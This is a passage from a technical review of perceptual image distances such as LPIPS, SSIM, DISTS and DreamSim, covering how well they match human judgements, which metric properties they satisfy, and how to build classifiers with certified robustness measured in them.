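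Several distances have appeared since 2025. *Learning a distance measure from the information-estimation geometry of data* (2025) derives one from a network trained to remove noise, and *Multidimensional Observer Model and Perceptual Dimensions of Human Image Quality Assessment* (2026) simulates an observer making the two-alternative forced choice (2AFC).

In *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026) change the question the most, by asking how similar two images are in an aspect named in a text prompt, such as "lighting" or "cat pose". Their measure, TPIPS, is a vision-language model trained on about a million human judgements. In its simplest version, the model computes an embedding from each image together with the prompt, and the similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. In a video of a camera circling a teacup, the similarity to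 the first frame hardly changes for "number of cups" but varies strongly for "cup handle position".

### Agreement on unattacked images

The table gives 2AFC scores in percent. LPIPS scores differ slightly between sources, so only numbers in the same column are comparable. Ding and colleagues report PSNR, a logarithmic rescaling of the squared pixel error, instead of L2.

| Distance | BAPPS, Zhang and colleagues | BAPPS, Ding and colleagues | BAPPS, Wang and colleagues | NIGHTS, Wang and colleagues |
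| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L2 or PSNR | 63.2 | 63.3 | – | – |
| SSIM | 63.1 | 64.0 | – | – |
| MS-SSIM | – | 61.7 | – | – |
| LPIPS | 69.8 (AlexNet), 69.2 (VGG) | 69.2 (VGG) | 68.4 | 76.4 |
| DISTS | – | 68.9 | – | – |
| DreamSim | – | – | 68.3 | 96.2 |
| TPIPS, prompt "overall" | – | – | 67.3 | 94.0 |

On BAPPS, SSIM is hardly better than L2, and its multi-scale form is slightly worse. Zhang and colleagues point out that SSIM was not designed for images whose parts have moved, which are common in BAPPS. LPIPS scores about six points higher than L2. Most of that gain comes from using a trained network, since AlexNet's features score 68.9% before any weights are fitted to human choices. Networks trained without labels score 67.2% to 68.4%, while a network with random weights scores 64.3%.

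How much LPIPS improves on L2 depends on the type of distortion. For ordinary distortions such as blur and shifts, L2 scores 59.9% and AlexNet-based LPIPS scores 73.9%. For artefacts left by neural networks, L2 scores 77.8% and LPIPS adds less than six points.

BAPPS scores no longer distinguish the leading distances. In Wang and colleagues' test, LPIPS and DreamSim differ by 0.1 points, and each score has a standard error of 0.2. The 2026 observer model reaches 68.8%, higher than the distances in its own comparison. These BAPPS scores are slightly above the 67% rate at which two people agree, and *Multidimensional Observer Model and Perceptual Dimensions of Human Image Quality Assessment* notes that five votes per triplet leave the human preferences uncertain. NIGHTS separates the distances much better. DreamSim leads with 96.2%, though it was trained on other triplets from the same dataset.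 TPIPS comes within about two points of that score without training on NIGHTS.

The ranking of these distances changes from one dataset to another. TID2013 contains 3,000 altered versions of 25 photographs, each with an average human quality score. Ding and colleagues report a rank correlation with those scores of 0.687 for PSNR, 0.727 for SSIM, 0.786 for MS-SSIM and 0.830 for DISTS, but only 0.670 for LPIPS. So LPIPS, which easily beats pixel norms on BAPPS, does no better on TID2013 than PSNR, a pixel-norm measure. Ding and colleagues add that designers have reused such databases for so long that newer measures may have been adapted to them.

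The gap is even larger for textures. Ding and colleagues had ten people rank 15 versions of each of ten textures, including blurred copies, synthetic imitations and fresh samples of the same texture. The rank correlation with their judgments was 0.910 for DISTS, 0.392 for LPIPS and 0.307 for SSIM. The test favors DISTS because it measures the same tolerance DISTS was trained for, but it also shows that LPIPS assigns large distances to a common type of change that people don't see as large.

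Fitting a distance more closely to human data doesn't reliably help it match people on other data. When Zhang and colleagues let BAPPS training change all of AlexNet instead of only the channel weights, the score on BAPPS's artificial distortions rose from 78.7% to 80.6%, but the score on the output of real programs fell from 65.3% to 64.3%. *PerceptNet* (2019) found that networks trained on BAPPS did poorly on older quality datasets, and vice versa.

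Some of the disagreement arises because similarity depends on which aspect of the images people are asked to compare. Wang and colleagues showed people three images and asked which was the odd one out in a named aspect. LPIPS matched a randomly chosen person's answer 46.2% of the time, DreamSim 50.5%, and the best version of TPIPS 64.7%, where guessing would give 33.3%. A distance that returns one number for a pair of images can't measure similarity in colour and pose separately, so choosing it for a threat model also means choosing which kinds of similarity count.

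### The perceptual study of Laidlaw and colleagues

Neither BAPPS nor NIGHTS contains adversarial examples. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore tested whether LPIPS tracks how visible such examples are, before using it to train classifiers. They took photographs from 100 ImageNet classes and altered them with seven attacks:

- an L∞ attack and an L2 attack;
- an attack on the values that JPEG compression stores;
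- StAdv, which bends the picture by moving pixels slightly;
- ReColorAdv, which changes colours across the whole picture;
- two attacks that search within a given LPIPS distance, called Perceptual Projected Gradient Descent and the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack.

Each attack was run at three strengths. The target classifier was trained to resist that attack, because an undefended one fails under changes too faint for the attacks to be told apart.

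Online participants then took a same-or-different test on the original and altered photographs, with the timing used for BAPPS. The study collected about 14,000 answers, five for each of 2,800 pairs. Laidlaw and colleagues define the perceptibility of an attack at a given strength as the share of "different" answers. Participants answered "different" for only 4.1% of the identical pairs, so they were seldom guessing.

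For each attack and strength, the researchers compared perceptibility with the average LPIPS distance between the photographs. The correlation was 0.94 when LPIPS used AlexNet and almost as high when it used a standard ResNet-50. The main text charts the correlations for L2 and SSIM without giving their values, but the researchers report that L2 did worse than even LPIPS with an untrained network.

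The result supports using LPIPS to compare different kinds of change, which pixel norms fail to do. In a separate comparison of five of the attacks, Laidlaw and colleagues found that pixel norms gave the attacks widely different distances, whereas LPIPS gave similar distances to changes that were about equally visible. A single LPIPS radius can therefore correspond to roughly the same visibility for noise, bending and recolouring.

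The correlation of 0.94 is based on averages, though. It comes from 21 data points, one for each of seven attacks at three strengths, and each point pools many photographs. If LPIPS were far too high for some photographs and far too low for others, the errors could cancel out within a point. If the 21 points were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.86 to 0.98. AlexNet was also the best of several networks tried, and reporting the best result tends to inflate the correlation slightly. The study is good evidence that LPIPS ranks types of attack by visibility, but much weaker support for using one LPIPS threshold on every image.

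### From average agreement to the worst case

An agreement score is an average over chosen test images, but a certificate covers every image inside a ball. A distance could match people on all 36,300 test triplets in BAPPS and still assign almost zero to an obvious change that no BAPPS distortion produces. Even a small ball around an image would then contain the changed version. A 64-by-64 colour patch has 12,288 values, so random sampling is unlikely to find such a failure, but an attacker can search for one.

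The attacks in Laidlaw and colleagues' study searched for images that fool a classifier. None looked for the most visible change at a given LPIPS distance, which would directly test the distance itself.

The 2AFC score is also unaffected by differences in a distance's scale between images, because each comparison only considers which of two images is closer to the same reference. If a distance gave values ten times larger around photographs of dogs than around photographs of cars, its score would not change, but a radius of 0.3 would allow much smaller alterations to the dog photographs. Same-or-different tests are more informative about scale because they compare pairs built from different originals.

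Averaging over people also hides a choice about which viewers the threat model should represent. If half the participants notice a change and half miss it, whether the change counts as imperceptible depends on that choice. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators do not represent all viewers, and the same is likely true of other datasets collected from online workers.

Ding and colleagues ran an experiment closer to a worst-case test. Starting from white noise, they repeatedly adjusted the image to reduce its distance from a reference photograph. The search recovered the photograph with DISTS, and most of its structure with LPIPS, though visible artefacts remained. The search failed badly with two other measures, both of which discard some of the information in the image, even though the measured distance had fallen far below its starting value. One of these, GMSD, had a rank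 correlation with human scores of 0.804 on TID2013, compared with 0.670 for LPIPS.

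## What a certificate requires of a distance

Perceptual distances are designed to match human judgements, and most of them, as published, don't satisfy the metric axioms. This hardly affects a single certificate, because the proof needs only a limit on how fast the scores can change. But it matters a great deal for some certification methods, and for what a radius means to a person looking at the images.

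### The minimum

Suppose that a classifier puts image x in class y, and let gⱼ(x) = F_y(x) − Fⱼ(x) be its lead over a rival class j. The margin M is the smallest of these leads. Suppose also that for every other image x′ and every rival j,

|gⱼ(x) − gⱼ(x′)| ≤ K · d(x, x′).

Each lead is at least M to begin with, so at x′ it is still at least M − K · d(x, x′). This is positive whenever d(x, x′) < M / K, which gives

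certified radius in d = M / K.

If F has Lipschitz constant L from d to L2 on the scores, we can take K = √2 L, which gives the familiar formula. Bounding the leads directly can give a smaller K, because the lead between two scores doesn't change when both rise or fall by the same amount.

Brau and colleagues state the Lipschitz condition for metric spaces, but this argument doesn't need d to be a metric. It involves no third image, so it doesn't use the triangle inequality. It never swaps x and x′, so d need not be symmetric. The distance between two different images can also be zero, but the bound then forces the classifier to give both exactly the same leads, so a classifier certified in a distance that ignores colour must ignore colour too.

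### Methods that do need the triangle inequality

A nearest-prototype classifier stores some labelled examples and gives a new image x the label of the closest one. Let a be the distance from x to the nearest prototype of its own class and b the distance to the nearest prototype of any other class. If x moves by r, the triangle inequality implies that the first distance is at most a + r and the second is at least b − r. The label therefore can't change while r < (b − a) / 2. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, proved this bound for any pseudometric (which they call a "semi-metric"). An earlier proof by Saralajew and colleagues worked only for distances that come from a norm-like function.

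Without the triangle inequality, the bound can be false. For example, if images are described by a single feature, with a cat prototype at 0 and a dog prototype at 1, an image at 0.4 is at distances 0.4 and 0.6 from them. The certified radius is half the gap, 0.1, which can take the image exactly to the boundary at 0.5. Squared distances of 0.16 and 0.36 also give a radius of 0.1, but a squared distance of 0.1 is a move of 0.316, which can take the image to 0.716, well past the boundary.

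Center smoothing is a form of randomized smoothing for models whose output is not a class. According to *LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023), its proof also needs the distance to be symmetric and satisfy the triangle inequality. Perceptual distances generally don't satisfy the triangle inequality, and using an approximate version instead makes the bound very loose.

### Squared distances in disguise

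LPIPS, as Zhang and colleagues first published it, sums squared differences without taking a square root, so it can violate the triangle inequality. Suppose three images produce the activations (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) at a single position with two channels, both with a weight of 1. After scaling to length 1, the middle vector is 0.586 from each of the others, but the outer two are 2 apart, which is more than the total of 1.17 through the middle one. The square roots of these distances, 0.765, 0.765 and 1.414, satisfy the inequality. Voráček and Hein write the same sum as d², so their LPIPS is the square root, as it is in Laidlaw and colleagues' variant.

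Cosine distance, which DreamSim uses, has the same flaw. For two vectors u and v of length 1,

‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2u·v = 2(1 − cos(u, v)),

so the cosine distance is half the squared Euclidean distance. The conversion to a cosine radius is therefore r² / 2. An embedding radius of 0.283 becomes a cosine radius of 0.04, and half that embedding radius, 0.141, becomes only 0.01.

Brunet, Vrscay and Wang (2012), in *On the Mathematical Properties of the Structural Similarity Index*, split SSIM into two factors, S₁ for brightness and S₂ for contrast and structure. Neither 1 − S₁ nor 1 − S₂ obeys the triangle inequality. Three plain grey patches with brightness 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 show this for 1 − S₁, which here equals 1 − SSIM because S₂ is 1 for any pair of them. The value is 0.20 for each neighbouring pair and 0.53 for the outer pair, which is more than the sum of the other two, 0.40.

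Brunet and colleagues proved that the roots are well behaved. Written out, the first is

√(1 − S₁) = |μx − μy| / √(μx² + μy² + c₁),

an ordinary distance divided by a term that grows with the brightness of both patches. The second has the same shape, with each patch's deviations from its own mean in place of μ. For the grey patches the roots are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.73. Both roots satisfy the triangle inequality for patches of any size, and so does their combination √(2 − S₁ − S₂), which is zero only for identical patches.

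This combination differs slightly from SSIM because 1 − S₁S₂ contains an extra product term. The two agree whenever one factor equals 1, and most common distortions hardly change the local brightness, so they usually stay close. Brunet and colleagues found a correlation of 0.967 between the new distance and SSIM across the 1,700 distorted images in the TID2008 database. On the full database, the new distance matched human ratings slightly less well than SSIM did. In a later chapter, *Optimizing Image Quality*, Brunet, Channappayya and colleagues remark that the plain sum (1 − S₁) + (1 − S₂) is also a metric. The grey patches are a counterexample, so the root is necessary.

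The result also applies to DISTS, whose two terms have the same form as S₁ and S₂. Since its weights add up to 1, DISTS is a weighted sum of squared distances, so its square root obeys the triangle inequality.

| Distance | Published form | Form that obeys the triangle inequality | Zero between different images? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted pixel norm | ‖W(x − y)‖ | the same | only if W removes a pattern completely |
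| SSIM | 1 − S₁S₂ | √(2 − S₁ − S₂) | no |
| LPIPS | sum of squares | its square root | possible |
| DISTS | 1 − Σ(αl + βs) | its square root | not if the colour channels have positive weights |
| DreamSim | 1 − cos | √(2(1 − cos)) | possible |

Taking the root is necessary because a Lipschitz bound in a squared distance is useless. Suppose a lead g satisfied |g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ K · d² for every pair of images, where d is an embedding distance. As x fades gradually into x′, its embedding follows a path of some length ℓ. If we divide that path into n equal steps, each covers a distance of at most ℓ / n, so g changes by at most Kℓ² / n² per step and Kℓ² / n in total. Since n can be arbitrarily large, g can't change at all, and the classifier must give every image the same leads.

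A certificate does not require the triangle inequality, but the inequality matters once a Lipschitz bound must hold for all pairs of inputs. A function that is Lipschitz in d is also Lipschitz in the smallest total of d over any chain of steps between two inputs. For a squared distance, that total shrinks to zero as the steps get smaller, so the function must be constant. The remedy is to prove the bound for the square root of the squared distance and then square the radius.

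### Moving a certificate from one distance to another

Suppose that d is never more than C times the L2 distance:

d(x, x′) ≤ C‖x − x′‖.

If d(x, x′) ≤ C‖x − x′‖ for some positive C, every image within r / C of x in L2 is within r of x in d, so a certified radius of r in d gives a certified radius of r / C in L2. The reverse conversion requires a lower bound. If d(x, x′) ≥ c‖x − x′‖ for some positive c, a certified radius of r in L2 gives a certified radius of c · r in d.

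The weighted norm that brought the shifted checkerboard to within 1.6 of the original satisfies both bounds, with C = 1 and c = 0.05, where c is the factor by which the norm shrinks the finest pattern. A certified radius of 2 in this distance also gives a radius of 2 in L2, but an L2 radius of 2 gives only 0.1 in the weighted distance, which is far too small to include the shifted checkerboard.

An embedding that discards information maps some different images to the same point. The distance d between those images is 0 however far apart they are in L2, so no positive c satisfies the inequality. This is unavoidable when the embedding has fewer entries than the image has pixel values, because a continuous function can't map a space into fewer dimensions without sending some different points to the same place. The LPIPS embedding has a great many entries, but it also discards information, such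 as the overall strength of the activations. L2 certificates therefore don't convert into certificates in these distances.

The conversion to L2 works in principle but may yield very little. The resulting radius is M / (K · C), and for a network trained in the ordinary way C can be very large. If C were 100, an embedding radius of 0.283 would guarantee only 0.0028 in L2, a fiftieth of the usual benchmark radius of 36/255. The certificate in d would still be correct. It would simply not rule out that a tiny change of pixels moves the image out of the ball. (How to control K, and whether anyone can control C without spoiling the distance, are subjects of later sections.)

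### Human similarity is not a metric either

The psychologist Amos Tversky raised a more basic objection in *Features of Similarity* (1977). He argued that human judgements of similarity violate the rules of a metric, so no metric can reproduce them exactly.

The evidence is strongest against symmetry. In one experiment, 32 people saw two block letters flash up one after the other and said whether the letters were identical. They knew one of the letters, the standard, in advance. They wrongly answered "same" 17.1% of the time when the standard contained the other letter, as E contains F, and 12.4% of the time when the other letter contained the standard. Tversky's explanation was that people focus on the letter they are judging, so its extra strokes count for more than those of the standard. Under a second rule, everything is equally similar to itself, yet people are more likely to call two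 identical stimuli "same" for some stimuli than for others.

Tversky argued against the triangle inequality with an example rather than an experiment. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because of geography, and Cuba was similar to Russia because of politics, but Jamaica and Russia have little in common. Tversky conceded that such examples don't necessarily refute the inequality. Yearsley, Barque-Duran and colleagues (2017), in *The triangle inequality constraint in similarity judgments*, tested it by assuming that similarity falls off exponentially with distance. Under that assumption, the inequality requires the similarity of A and C to be at least the similarity of A and B multiplied by the similarity of B and C. If A and B score 0.8 and so do B and C, then A and C must score at least 0.64.

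Yearsley and colleagues found violations significantly more often than chance would produce in 4 of 19 sets of countries and 10 of 21 sets of other things, such as razor, knife and fork. A stricter analysis found them in 3 of the country sets, which is not clearly more than chance, and in 14 of the others. They had picked sets that seemed likely to produce violations, so the experiment shows that violations exist but not how common they are.

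The Jamaica and Russia example violates the triangle inequality because people change the aspect they compare halfway through. This is less likely when they compare a photograph with an attacker's slightly altered version, although a distance that combines pose, layout and colour could well have the same problem. Asymmetry is more relevant to certifying image classifiers, since the letter experiment tested perception. Tversky still thought symmetry "a useful approximation" in many settings. Later researchers have looked for models that fit the exceptions. Kaushik and Thompson (2024), in *Modelling metric violations in (geometric) conceptual spaces*, try to reproduce them in a geometric model, while *Tversky Neural Networks* replaces geometry with a trainable comparison of shared and distinctive features.

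A single certificate could use an asymmetric distance, with the original photograph as the standard and the altered one as the variant. But a Lipschitz bound for all pairs would make no use of the asymmetry, because it limits the change in a lead by both K · d(x, x′) and K · d(x′, x), and the smaller limit applies.

Setting d to zero for every change that people can't see causes a similar problem. Few people could tell a photograph from a copy that is one brightness level darker, or that copy from one a level darker still, yet the first and the fiftieth look plainly different. A classifier with a Lipschitz bound in d would have to give all fifty copies the same scores, and by the same reasoning nearly every other image too. Changes that nobody notices therefore need small positive distances, and the choice of radius has to account for which changes are invisible.

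### One radius, many thresholds

That radius is hard to choose for pixel distances because changes become visible at different distances on different images. Winkler and Süsstrunk, in *Visibility of Noise in Natural Images*, had 13 observers look for noise in grey photographs and adjusted its strength until each could only just find it. The threshold was always lowest on a plain grey image. On photographs it rose roughly as the 0.74 power of the lowest local contrast in any small square of the noisy region, so ten times the contrast hid about 5.5 times as much noise. The root of SSIM's second factor overcorrects for this. In high-contrast windows, a fixed value of it permits noise in direct proportion to contrast, so ten times the contrast permits ten times as much noise.

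Observers told Winkler and Süsstrunk that they looked for the spots where the noise was easiest to see. SSIM and LPIPS average over the whole image, so one conspicuous spot can have little effect on the score. *Optimizing Image Quality* suggests scoring an image by its worst patch instead. This is compatible with certification if each patch's distance obeys the triangle inequality, because the largest of those distances then obeys it too.

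*Visual masking in natural scenes* mapped thresholds patch by patch in 30 photographs and found that they varied with visual complexity, the fineness of the texture and overall brightness, as well as contrast. In *The visibility of Eidolon distortions in things and stuff*, Mahncke, Eicke-Kanani and colleagues (2025) scrambled the local arrangement of pixels and asked people to pick the odd one out of three pictures. The scrambling was harder to detect in textures than in scenes with clear objects. The pictures appeared to one side of where people were looking, so the exact thresholds don't apply to images viewed directly.

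A certified radius of 0.283 in an embedding distance guarantees the same answer throughout the ball, but whether the ball contains every change a viewer would miss depends on the image. Suppose that changes become visible at an embedding distance of 0.1 on a photograph of clear sky and at 0.55 on one of grass. The certified radius is then nearly three times the threshold for the sky and about half the threshold for the grass. Reducing the radius to 0.1 would exclude most of the invisible changes to the grass, while increasing it to 0.55 would include obvious changes to the sky.

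Cullen and colleagues accept that certificates might be used to rank inputs by risk, but only as a heuristic. Even the ranking can be wrong when thresholds vary. With the same numbers, a radius of 0.3 on the grass seems safer than 0.2 on the sky, but it is only about half the grass threshold, while the sky radius is about twice the sky threshold.

One option is to divide each radius by the image's own threshold t(x), giving M / (K · t(x)). The proof permits this because a single certificate measures every distance from x and so doesn't need symmetry. But t(x) is hard to find for an image that nobody has tested on people. Mahncke and colleagues tried 12 computed measures as predictors of what their participants could see, from squared pixel error to statistics designed for describing texture. The 12 did not include LPIPS or DreamSim. The texture statistics did best, but they were still substantially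 worse than a model given only the image's identity and how strongly it had been scrambled. Until some measure matches that model, a single perceptual radius can at best represent an average level of visibility across many images.

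## Giving a network a Lipschitz bound in a perceptual distance

When the perceptual distance is an embedding distance d_φ, a classifier with a Lipschitz bound in d_φ is easy to build by fixing the embedding φ and training an ordinary 1-Lipschitz network on φ(x). The combined classifier has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 in d_φ, however unstable φ itself may be. This is the only way to get such a bound, because any score that is Lipschitz in d_φ must be a function of φ(x).

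### Why the score depends only on the embedding

Let F be a single score computed from an image. F is L-Lipschitz in d_φ exactly when F(x) = g(φ(x)) for some function g that is L-Lipschitz in L2 on the embeddings.

If F has this form, the bound follows in one line:

|F(x) − F(x′)| = |g(φ(x)) − g(φ(x′))| ≤ L‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ = L · d_φ(x, x′).

Conversely, suppose F is L-Lipschitz in d_φ. Two images with the same embedding are at distance zero, so they have the same score. We can therefore define g at the point φ(x) to be F(x), and the bound on F becomes a Lipschitz bound on g. This defines g only at vectors that some image produces. A formula that Edward McShane published in 1934 extends it to every other vector z:

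g(z) = inf over x of [F(x) + L‖z − φ(x)‖].

Moving z by some distance changes each term in brackets by at most L times that distance, so their infimum, g(z), also changes by at most that much. At z = φ(x′), the term for x = x′ equals F(x′), and no other term is smaller because of the bound on F. For example, if L = 1 and the only two images have embeddings 0 and 1 and scores 0.2 and 0.8, then g(0.5) = min(0.2 + 0.5, 0.8 + 0.5) = 0.7.

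Mojżesz Kirszbraun's theorem, also from 1934, extends all of a classifier's scores together without increasing the L2 constant, so the certified radius is M / (√2 L), as before. Bounding each score separately gives a smaller certified radius of M / (2L), because two scores with constant L can approach each other at a rate of 2L.

A 1-Lipschitz architecture might still be unable to represent every permitted g. Brau and colleagues cite a partial answer from Murari and colleagues, who proved that 1-Lipschitz residual networks (which add each layer's input back to its output) with ReLU activations can approximate any scalar 1-Lipschitz function on a compact set. Brau and colleagues know of no such result for functions with several outputs. Given the scalar result, one scalar network per class would be enough in principle, but with the smaller radius.

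### Weighted pixel norms

In the linear case, φ(x) = Ax for a fixed matrix A, and the distance is the weighted pixel norm d(x, x′) = ‖A(x − x′)‖. Feeding Ax instead of x to a 1-Lipschitz network makes its output 1-Lipschitz in d as a function of x.

Suppose two numbers, brightness and colour, describe an image, and A multiplies brightness by 2 and colour by 0.5. A radius of 0.3 in d allows a change of 0.15 in brightness alone or 0.6 in colour alone. If brightness changes by 0.1, colour can still change by up to about 0.45, because (2 × 0.1)² + (0.5 × 0.45)² is about 0.3². The certified region is an ellipse four times as long in colour as in brightness.

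In a network certified in L2, an ordinary first layer with a spectral norm of 2 would halve every certified radius. Here A is part of the distance's definition, so it doesn't enter the Lipschitz constant. Multiplying A by ten therefore makes every certified radius ten times larger, but the certificates still cover exactly the same images. Radii are comparable only if they are measured in the same distance at the same scale.

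One way to choose A is by spatial frequency. In *Banach Wasserstein GAN*, Adler and Lunz (2018) trained image generators with Sobolev norms, which in their L2 form multiply the part of an image at frequency ξ by (1 + |ξ|²)^(s/2). A negative s gives fine patterns less weight. With s = −1.5 and frequencies scaled to run up to 5, as in their experiments, average brightness has weight 1 and the finest patterns have weight about 0.087. A radius of 0.3 would then allow an L2 change of about 3.4 in the finest patterns.

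Such a norm suits the shifted checkerboard, but it probably does worse than L2 on the photographs that Sen and colleagues tested. L2 already underrated noise in those photographs compared with a loss of contrast, and this norm would probably underrate it further because noise usually contains more fine detail. The construction guarantees the Lipschitz bound whether or not A describes human vision.

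### A frozen deep embedding

The procedure is the same for a deep φ. The engineer freezes the weights of a perceptual network, such as the variant of LPIPS that Laidlaw and colleagues wrote as an embedding distance, and adds a head, a smaller network that turns embeddings into class scores. The head is an ordinary 1-Lipschitz network trained with the hinge loss, except that the target radius is in d_φ. At test time, one pass through φ and the head gives the margin. A margin of 0.4 certifies a radius of 0.283, as in L2, but measured in d_φ.

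The proof makes no assumption about φ, so φ may contain attention layers, even though these have no finite Lipschitz constant in their usual form. The head must not receive anything except the embedding, though. If it also received the pixels, two images with the same embedding could get different scores. An engineer who wants the head to use pixels has to include them in the distance, for example with the longer embedding (φ(x), λx), whose distance is

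√(d_φ(x, x′)² + λ²‖x − x′‖²).

With λ = 0.05, the two checkerboards are at least 0.05 × 32 = 1.6 apart, regardless of φ. The extended distance is also a true metric, since it is zero only for identical images.

A frozen embedding limits how large certified radii can be. If the embeddings of two images with different labels are D apart and the classifier labels both correctly, their certified radii cannot add up to more than D. In *CANDOR*, Tayebi Arasteh, Nebelung and Truhn (2026) derive a bound of this kind for Lipschitz heads on frozen medical image encoders whose embeddings have length 1. If two such images have a cosine similarity of 0.95, then D = √(2 − 1.9) = 0.316, so no head can give both a radius above 0.16.

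The same study measured how often images with different labels lie close together. For each chest X-ray showing a given finding, Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues compared its similarity to the five most similar X-rays with the finding and the five most similar without it, drawn from groups of equal size. Depending on the encoder, 27.7% to 46.3% of the X-rays were more similar to the ones without the finding. Linear heads missed 30.1% of these, compared with 16.5% of the rest. A better head might classify more of them correctly, but it could not move their embeddings away from those of X-rays without the finding.

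These encoders were not fitted to human similarity judgements, but a perceptual embedding is likely to have the same difficulty when classes differ in details that most people consider minor, as two species of sparrow do.

### From the embedding radius to pixels

Dividing a certified radius in d_φ by an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of φ gives a certified L2 radius in pixel space. A d_φ radius of 0.283 guarantees an L2 radius of 0.283 if φ has Lipschitz constant 1, but only 0.0057 if the best proven bound is 50.

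According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, such bounds are too large to be useful for a standard pretrained network. In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) prove the conversion for a constant that limits only how far φ stretches distances from x. Their proof uses this constant only for images inside the final ball, so a bound that holds near x would be enough. This helps if the network is less sensitive to changes around x than elsewhere, but the local bound still has to be proved.

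Smoothing can give φ a known Lipschitz constant without retraining it. If every embedding has length 1, averaging φ over Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ gives a new embedding whose L2 constant is at most √(2/π) / σ, or about 0.8 / σ. With σ = 0.5 the constant is 1.6, and an embedding radius of 0.283 guarantees a pixel radius of 0.177. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) builds a certified classifier on an encoder smoothed this way. But the certificate then applies to distances between averaged embeddings, which may not match human judgements as well as d_φ does. Averaging can also bring the embeddings of different images closer, which reduces the margins.

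In *Feature-Space Smoothing*, Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026) bound how far an attack can move the smoothed embedding from the original embedding of the clean image. They tested three frozen encoders and measured the L2 radius within which the cosine similarity provably stays above 0.5. For CLIP with σ = 0.5, this radius averaged 0.101. It rose to 0.455 when they placed a trained denoiser before the encoder and a small correction network after it.

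A cosine similarity of 0.5 allows the embedding to move by a distance of 1, far more than most heads could tolerate. A head with an embedding radius of 0.283 needs a similarity of at least 0.96. The formula of Xia and colleagues implies that an image with the average radius of 0.455 has a guaranteed similarity of only 0.89 even without an attack, so an embedding radius of 0.283 would give it no pixel radius.

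### Why an L2 constraint on the whole network is not enough

A classifier whose layers are all 1-Lipschitz in L2 can still have a large Lipschitz constant in d_φ, for the same reason that L2 certificates don't convert to d_φ. In the example with brightness and colour, a colour change of 0.6 in L2 is 0.3 in d, but the network's score may change by 0.6, so its constant in d can be as high as 2. If the network gives different scores to two images with the same embedding, it has no finite constant.

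So a 1-Lipschitz classifier trained directly on pixels has no certificate in the distance of a separate perceptual network. When both φ and the head are constrained, the head's Lipschitz bound gives the certified radius in d_φ, and the bound on φ converts that radius to pixels.

### Training the embedding together with the classifier

If the margin loss also changes φ, the certificate in d_φ remains mathematically correct, but d_φ can stop matching perceived similarity. Training φ may still be attractive because classifiers usually become more accurate when training adjusts the whole network.

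In an extreme case, training could map every image that the network classifies as a cat to one point and every image that it classifies as a dog to another, 10 units away. A 1-Lipschitz head could then certify a radius of 5 for every image. A tabby and a Siamese cat would be at distance 0, while two copies of a photograph that differ only by invisible noise would be 10 apart if the network classified one as a cat and the other as a dog. The certificate would guarantee only that the label stays the same as long as the network classifies the image the same way.

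If φ is trained with the classifier, the margin loss does not prevent φ from changing the distance in ways that make the loss easier to reduce. Doubling all embedding distances doubles the margins that a 1-Lipschitz head can achieve, although no prediction becomes more stable. Shrinking the distances between visibly different images of the same class to zero also makes the loss easier to reduce. Freezing φ before the classifier sees any training labels prevents both. Trainable layers added after the frozen φ are safe if they are 1-Lipschitz, because they are part of the head. An engineer who wants to adapt φ would have to freeze it afterwards and compare the new distance with human judgements again.

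Khan and colleagues had a different goal, which was to make the model robust to pixel changes. They trained φ jointly with a linear head. For each training image x, they drew a noisy copy y and penalized the embedding whenever ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ exceeded L‖x − y‖, with a target of L = 0.032. They then froze φ and fitted other heads, including one that compares the embedding with those of stored prototypes.

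As L approaches zero, the penalty alone pushes the embedding toward mapping all images to the same point. The classification loss prevented that, and accuracy stayed high even with L = 0. But a smaller L also shrinks the distances between classes, so the pixel radius ε / L does not grow in proportion to 1 / L.

The target was not a proven bound either, since 25% of the sampled pairs on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 still violated it after training. On CIFAR-10 the average stretch was 0.081, about 2.5 times the target. Dividing an embedding radius of 0.01 by the target would give a pixel radius of 0.31, while dividing by the average stretch gives 0.12. Even 0.12 is too large to certify, because a certificate must use the largest stretch, which is at least as high as the average.

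Khan and colleagues therefore describe their models' robustness as empirical. On MNIST, the penalized model with a prototype head kept about 53% accuracy under an L∞ attack of size 0.2, which reduced the unpenalized models' accuracy to almost zero. On CIFAR-10, the average L2 change needed to fool the prototype model was 0.194 with or without the penalty.

### Penalties in a dual norm

Adler and Lunz give a more general recipe for encouraging a Lipschitz bound in a chosen norm. Their lemma involves the dual norm, which measures a gradient v by the fastest rise it can produce per unit of distance:

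‖v‖\* = the largest value of v · h / ‖h‖ over all directions h.

A differentiable function is γ-Lipschitz in a norm exactly when the dual norm of its gradient is at most γ everywhere. If the function is γ-Lipschitz, its rate of change in any direction h is at most γ‖h‖, so the dual norm of its gradient is at most γ. Conversely, if the dual norm is at most γ everywhere, integrating the rate of change along the straight line from x to x′ shows that the function changes by at most γ‖x − x′‖.

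If A is diagonal, the dual norm of v for the weighted norm ‖Ah‖ is the L2 length of v after dividing each entry by its weight. Suppose a score rises by 1 per unit of brightness and 1 per unit of colour. Its Lipschitz constant in L2 is √2 ≈ 1.41. With weights of 2 for brightness and 0.5 for colour, the constant is the dual norm, √(0.5² + 2²) ≈ 2.06. If colour had a weight of 0, the dual norm would be finite only if the score did not depend on colour, which agrees with the factorization result.

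To use the lemma in training, Adler and Lunz added a term that pushes the dual norm towards γ at random points on the lines between real and generated images. This takes little more computation than the usual L2 penalty if the dual norm is easy to compute. On CIFAR-10, the Sobolev norm with s = −1.5 scored 8.26 on a standard measure of generated images, compared with 7.86 for an earlier generator trained with the L2 penalty.

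An approximate constraint cannot support a certificate, though it may be good enough for generating images. The proof of the lemma adds up changes along a whole line, so a single steep stretch between the sampled points can break the bound. *Gradient penalty from a maximum margin perspective* (2019) likewise notes that the gradient condition must hold for every input, while the usual penalty enforces it only softly and only at interpolated points. Khan and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 show that a penalized network can remain far from its target even at the points sampled during training.

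### Edit distance for text

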